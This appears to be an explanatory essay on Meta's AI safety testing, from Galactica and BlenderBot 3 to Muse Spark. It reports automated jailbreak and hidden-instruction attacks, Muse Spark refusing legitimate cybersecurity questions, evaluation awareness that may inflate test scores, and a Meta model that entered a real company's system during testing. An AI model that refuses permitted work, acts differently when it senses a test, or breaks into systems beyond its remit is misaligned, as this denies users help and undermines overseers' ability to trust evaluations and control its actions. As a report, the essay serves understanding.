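Meta's automated test used 202 harmful requests. It started with the plain request, then tried published tricks and page-long prompts that disguised the request, and finally used a language model that conversed with Muse Spark and adjusted its approach after each failure. By the end, the attacks had succeeded on 44.6% of the requests against Muse Spark, compared with 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.7% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

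The assistant, with all its safeguards, did worse than the bare model. Attacks initially succeeded on 63% of requests. Meta traced most of the difference to the product's standing instructions, which made the model more likely to comply. Rewriting them before launch reduced the success rate to 52%. In 2022 Meta had run Safety Bench only on the unfiltered BlenderBot 3, on the natural assumption that components added around a model make it safer.

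Safeguards still block harmless requests, as Galactica's word filter did. In its default mode, the assistant refused 30.3% of legitimate cybersecurity questions, while the model on its own refused 11%.

Meta also tested Muse Spark for the kind of failure that ended the Galactica demo. When a question referred to an image that was not attached, Muse Spark invented an answer 35% of the time, less often than the three competing models. But it declined to answer only 59.1% of questions that had no valid answer, the lowest rate of the four. On short factual questions, 74.3% of the answers it attempted were correct. None of these tests measures whether a long article is accurate, so they don't address much of what scientists objected to in Galactica.

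A newer difficulty is that models can recognise a test. Muse Spark's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2% of samples from Meta's private benchmarks. Meta found signs that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of the 20 evaluations it examined, and none of the 3 concerned dangerous capabilities. A model may therefore score well on a published test because it recognised the test and behaved well in response.

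Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives a success rate of 0.5% for the automated attacks on harmful requests, compared with 25.2% for the previous version. Meta had reported 44.6% for that previous version in April, so it must have run or scored the test differently, but the drop within the July report is still large. Version 1.1 also refused fewer harmless requests on a standard test, 4.8% instead of 8%.

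Because Meta opened this version to outside developers, who can connect it to software tools, Meta's testers tried to hijack the model through instructions hidden in files and other data. Testing models that can take actions is itself risky. In August 2026, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta model had entered a real company's system.

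## How critics and Meta's researchers explained the failures

Meta's critics agreed in 2022 that the company should have done more before opening its demos, but they asked for different things. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted "more serious user studies first", as Gizmodo quoted him, and more honesty about undesirable uses. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, came closer to asking for adversarial testing. Within days of Galactica's withdrawal, he called on Meta to add filters against dangerous uses and suggested that researchers probe their models for such hazards before release. He was thinking mainly of more advanced successors, whose training on chemistry and virology texts might help someone make a weapon.

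Hendrycks also said that Meta's AI division "does not have a safety team", unlike OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta did have researchers who worked on safety, and the BlenderBot group had been paying people to attack its systems since 2019. But the Galactica paper reports no such attacks, so this expertise may not have reached the small team that built the model. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, two academics pointed out that Meta had dissolved its Responsible Innovation team earlier in 2022. They thought that team, which had dealt with potential harms to society from Meta's products, might have prevented the misstep.

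The charge that Meta did too little adversarial testing rests on three premises: that people who asked the demos hostile questions quickly found serious failures, that Meta had not tested the systems this way itself, and that if it had, it would have fixed them or held them back. The third is needed to argue that testing would have prevented the failures, but not to argue that Meta was careless.

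### Who found the failures

Hostile questions quickly exposed BlenderBot 3's failures. Jeff Horwitz found some in a weekend by asking leading questions. But neutral questions could also expose failures, and BlenderBot 3 called Marietje Schaake a terrorist in response to one.

Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) attributed the discovery of Galactica's failures to "adversarial users running tests". That is true of the article on eating crushed glass, but many of the errors that troubled scientists appeared in response to ordinary requests. On launch day Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who co-wrote a book with the AI critic Gary Marcus, asked for a wiki article on the experiment to determine the gravitational constant. Physicists measure this constant, which sets the strength of gravity, from the tiny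 pull between weights in a laboratory. *Experiment with GALACTICA* (Davis, 2022) records that the output instead described a NASA space mission to test Einstein's theory of general relativity. The output abbreviated the mission's name to GP-B and then distinguished it from Gravity Probe B, which is the same mission.

Marcus found that Galactica got his birthday, education and research interests wrong. *Who Killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024) reports that nearly 85% of what it produced about him was untrue. When another user asked whether vaccines cause autism, Galactica answered both yes and no in the same reply.

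Galactica handled some ordinary requests well. A commenter under *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism...* (2022), a blog post by the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman, shared Galactica's unedited article on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words. The article was a clear and mostly accurate introduction. Meta had warned that Galactica did best on well-cited concepts, and machine-learning researchers have written a great deal about word embeddings.

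A red team looking for racism and dangerous advice could therefore have missed Galactica's most common fault. Specialists asking routine questions would have found it, so Conitzer's call for user studies is at least as relevant as the call for adversarial testing.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought much of the probing was unfair. He had promoted Galactica on Twitter and became its most prominent defender. Replying under Gelman's post, he described the model as a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests what a scientist might type next. He complained that people had prompted it with subjects such as the benefits of antisemitism and then declared it a danger to society. He compared this to banning kitchen knives because someone could stab a person with one. He added that most critics had never tried the demo.

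Gelman, who had not tried it either, replied that Meta had invited people to find weaknesses and that these prompts did so. He said he did not know whether Galactica's benefits would outweigh its harms. LeCun's comparison partly fits the crushed-glass article, whose author knew what he was asking for, but it doesn't fit Davis's query, because a student who made the same request might not notice that the article was about the wrong experiment. LeCun had also promised much more than a keyboard when he wrote on launch day that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

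### What Meta knew before release

Meta's researchers had published poor results from adversarial tests of BlenderBot 3, so it is wrong to say that Meta had done no such testing. A narrower criticism is fair, because the researchers described no systematic search for new failures in the finished chatbot and no attempt to provoke false claims about subjects such as elections.

The best evidence on Galactica comes from Ross Taylor, its lead author. In a November 2023 post quoted by Willison, he wrote that his team had been overstretched and had "lost situational awareness at launch by releasing demo of a base model without checks". The admission is credible because it reflects badly on him. The team's paper reports several safety benchmarks and the demo had a word filter, so he can't have meant that the team tested nothing. He may have meant that nobody had examined how the finished demo would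 respond to the public.

Taylor also wrote that the team had been "aware of what potential criticisms would be". It had put four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo and assumed visitors would accept a base model "warts and all". He said the team "lost sight of the obvious" under the workload.

In 2024 Taylor gave Lambert a somewhat different account, describing the launch as a deliberate risk. He said his small group was competing with perhaps 200 people at OpenAI and wanted to be first. The group thought a demo might be premature but would quickly show how people used such a model and help them catch up. They knew the community might not be ready, especially for something from Meta. Taylor thought the gamble would sometimes succeed if history were rerun several times.

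The 2023 post describes an oversight, while the 2024 interview describes a gamble. Both can be true if the team chose to launch early and was then too busy to prepare for a reaction it had foreseen. In both accounts, the team knew Galactica's main weakness when it released the model.

Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that big technology companies release such systems partly because they fear that someone else will do it first. Taylor also described pressure to be first, but it came from within his own small team. He said that language models were not a priority for Meta at the time.

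### Whether more testing would have stopped the releases

Meta had bad test results for BlenderBot 3 but still launched it with filters and warnings, so the case gives little support to the idea that such results would have made Meta hold a system back. Meta kept the demo online after the public found more failures. Joelle Pineau said it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses", Meyer reported, but she defended public demos as a way to make chatbots more robust.

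More red teaming could still have led to fixes. Meta's researchers later retrained the safety classifier on messages from the demo, which made it far better at judging such messages. Paid red teamers could have supplied some similar examples before launch, though probably with less variety.

Galactica would have been harder to repair. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, explained why in a letter to his readers shortly after the takedown, *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (Ng, 2022). He wrote that developers train language models to maximize the likelihood of the text in their training set, and a model that makes up facts can also do well at this. He thought researchers might need different training objectives or new model designs, and that the way forward was unclear. Better testing could have prompted Taylor's team to lower the temperature for citations,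 but it would not have made the articles reliable.

The team could choose whom to admit and what to promise them. Ng supported the scientific work but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo opened. He suggested limited-access trials, in which outsiders would check whether the model was useful while its developers looked for ways to reduce harm and documented their reasoning. Pineau came to a similar view a year later. "If I was to do it today, we would just manage the release," she told VentureBeat (2023).

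The argument from testing is therefore strongest if "held it back" includes opening a system to fewer people. Even so, Taylor's team expected criticism and released the system anyway. A list of documented errors might have changed the team's mind, since a specific false article is harder to dismiss than a general warning about hallucination, but Taylor's statements do not show whether it would have.

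### Why the Galactica demo came down

Meta's official notice gave no reason for the pause. When Vice requested comment for *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*, the company referred it to the same notice. LeCun was blunter on Twitter: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

In a comment on Gelman's post, LeCun said the reaction had so distressed the Papers with Code team that its members took the demo down themselves. He said neither Meta's publicity staff nor the laboratory's management had made the decision. He welcomed some of the criticism as informative but was angry that people had accused his colleagues of bad intentions.

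Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had removed the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". This fits Meta's decision to keep the model available to researchers, who were less likely to trust it blindly. Her explanation makes the withdrawal sound more like a considered precaution than LeCun's does. The two are compatible, because the fear that Galactica would mislead people was a large part of the criticism that upset the team.

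Taylor told Lambert that people would be astonished if they knew the "true reasons", but that he wasn't sure he could talk about them. If his team made the decision, as LeCun said, Taylor was in a position to know. His remark is a reason to doubt that the published explanations are complete, but it doesn't suggest a specific alternative.

LeCun and Michael Black, one of Galactica's earliest critics, were still arguing about the withdrawal in August 2024. LeCun accused Black of killing Galactica. According to Naik, Black replied that LeCun had killed it by promising more than it could do. Black also thought Meta had been right to remove the demo and keep the model available for research, because this made Galactica look like a prototype instead of a product.

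Criticism almost certainly prompted the withdrawal, given the timing. It is less clear who made the final decision and what worried them most.

### Expectations, reputation and the comparison with ChatGPT

Pineau blamed a gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver. She described Galactica as a low-key research release. People suddenly had "a product expectation", she told VentureBeat, and thought it was for writing their papers, which was not the intent. A Meta spokesman had likewise said in 2022 that there were "no product plans".

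The team's agreement with Overleaf contradicts this, since Taylor described the planned assistant as a "co-pilot for writing papers". Pineau was right that expectations were too high, but the people who built and promoted the model had helped raise them. Black also doubted that the public distinguishes a demo from a product when Meta releases it with a slick website and a lot of publicity.

Meta's reputation was another common explanation. Taylor doubted that a better model or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, would have helped. He said people still associated the company with the 2016 US election. Ng thought a lesser-known or more trusted company would have had more leeway. He noted that Stability AI had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and faced little criticism. But Ng did not consider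 the difference unfair, since a company's record matters and a large company can bring a flawed system to far more people.

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher who interviewed Taylor, called the backlash overblown and argued that it came before there were clear norms for language-model demos. That is a reason to judge the team less harshly, but it doesn't suggest that the critics misjudged the output.

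ChatGPT's release was a rough test of these explanations, and it showed that hallucination alone was not enough to make a public demo fail. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after Meta took Galactica down. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT also wrote confident falsehoods and called the problem "challenging" to fix. ChatGPT still gained an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

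LeCun thought people's reactions depended on which company had released the tool. He told Forbes a year later that if such a tool "doesn't come from a big tech company, then people get really impressed by it", as quoted by Nolan in *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'*. In a January 2023 tweet, quoted in Fast Company's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative*, he had written that established companies had "less to gain and more to lose" from flawed public demos than startups did.

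Meta's reputation probably made the reaction to Galactica worse, but it can't explain the withdrawal by itself, because Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online even though it made antisemitic remarks.

The products also differed. OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a general chatbot, so a user could enjoy a poem or get help with an email without relying on its facts. Meta offered Galactica for science, where a false reference defeats the purpose. In *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, Carpenter (2023) argued that ChatGPT had reached "a certain threshold of reliability" despite its faults, and contrasted it with Meta's two demos. Taylor gave much of the credit to the chat interface. ChatGPT users could ask for a poem directly, but Lambert recalled that Galactica would write one about a sad goldfish only if the user formatted the request as the heading of a document.

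ChatGPT and Galactica differed in their training, interface, purpose and developers' reputations, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The comparison is also weak evidence of whether Galactica's critics were right, because a popular system can still get scientific facts wrong.

### What Meta changed afterwards

The clearest consequence was a more cautious release of Llama, Meta's next major language model, in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get access. Asked why, LeCun said that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, with Galactica, "people threw vitriol at our face". But a week after the launch, someone posted a link to Llama's weights, the parameters needed to run it, on the message board 4chan. In July Meta made Llama 2 free for anyone to use, including businesses. LeCun told Forbes that Mark Zuckerberg had made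 this decision after a "big internal debate".

Meta had released Galactica without a responsible use guide, which advises people on how to use a model safely. Pineau also said that the company had since learned to provide one, and that it had applied the lessons of Galactica to its next generation of models.

LeCun and Pineau described lessons about access, guidance and expectations. Neither said the episode led to Meta's extensive red teaming of Llama 2. The order of events is weak evidence of a connection, because Meta had other reasons to test more by then. Other laboratories had published their red-teaming methods, ChatGPT had drawn public attention to language models, and Meta was now releasing a model for commercial use.

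Meta has since adopted something close to the hazard testing that Hendrycks wanted. Before Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, its researchers tested the model with PropensityBench, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Researchers at the university and Scale AI led the development of this framework, which places a model in complex, high-stakes scenarios. It is meant to measure what a model tends to do, while most safety tests measure what a model can do when asked.

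### The forecast of fake science

Some critics worried less about the demo than about what would follow it. Black predicted an era of "deep scientific fakes". Marcus wrote that the model, if nobody stopped it, would be the "tipping point in a gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation", as quoted in The Decoder's *Danger to science*. The academics in The Conversation described how this might happen. Language models would make fraudulent papers easy to mass-produce, and reviewers already short of time would struggle to weed them out.

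LeCun said in August 2024 that the forecast had failed and that language models had not hurt scientific publishing and, if anything, had helped it. Naik noted that LeCun had a professional stake in the technology and had invested in Perplexity, an AI search company. Black answered that his own criticism had been sincere. He used language models in his research and did not want to slow their development, but he wanted safeguards and new ethics rules for scientific publishing.

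Galactica's withdrawal did not prevent the harm that critics feared, because ChatGPT soon gave far more people a way to generate plausible scientific text. The critics' forecast is therefore about language models in general. LeCun's general impression of scientific publishing is weak evidence against it, because successful fakes go unnoticed.

Invented references are easier to count, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. To attribute an increase to language models, researchers would have to compare recent papers with those from before 2022, when authors also made citation errors. They would also have to separate carelessness from fraud, since an honest scientist might let a chatbot format a bibliography and miss an invented title. Counting invented references could also miss fabricated studies that cite only real papers.
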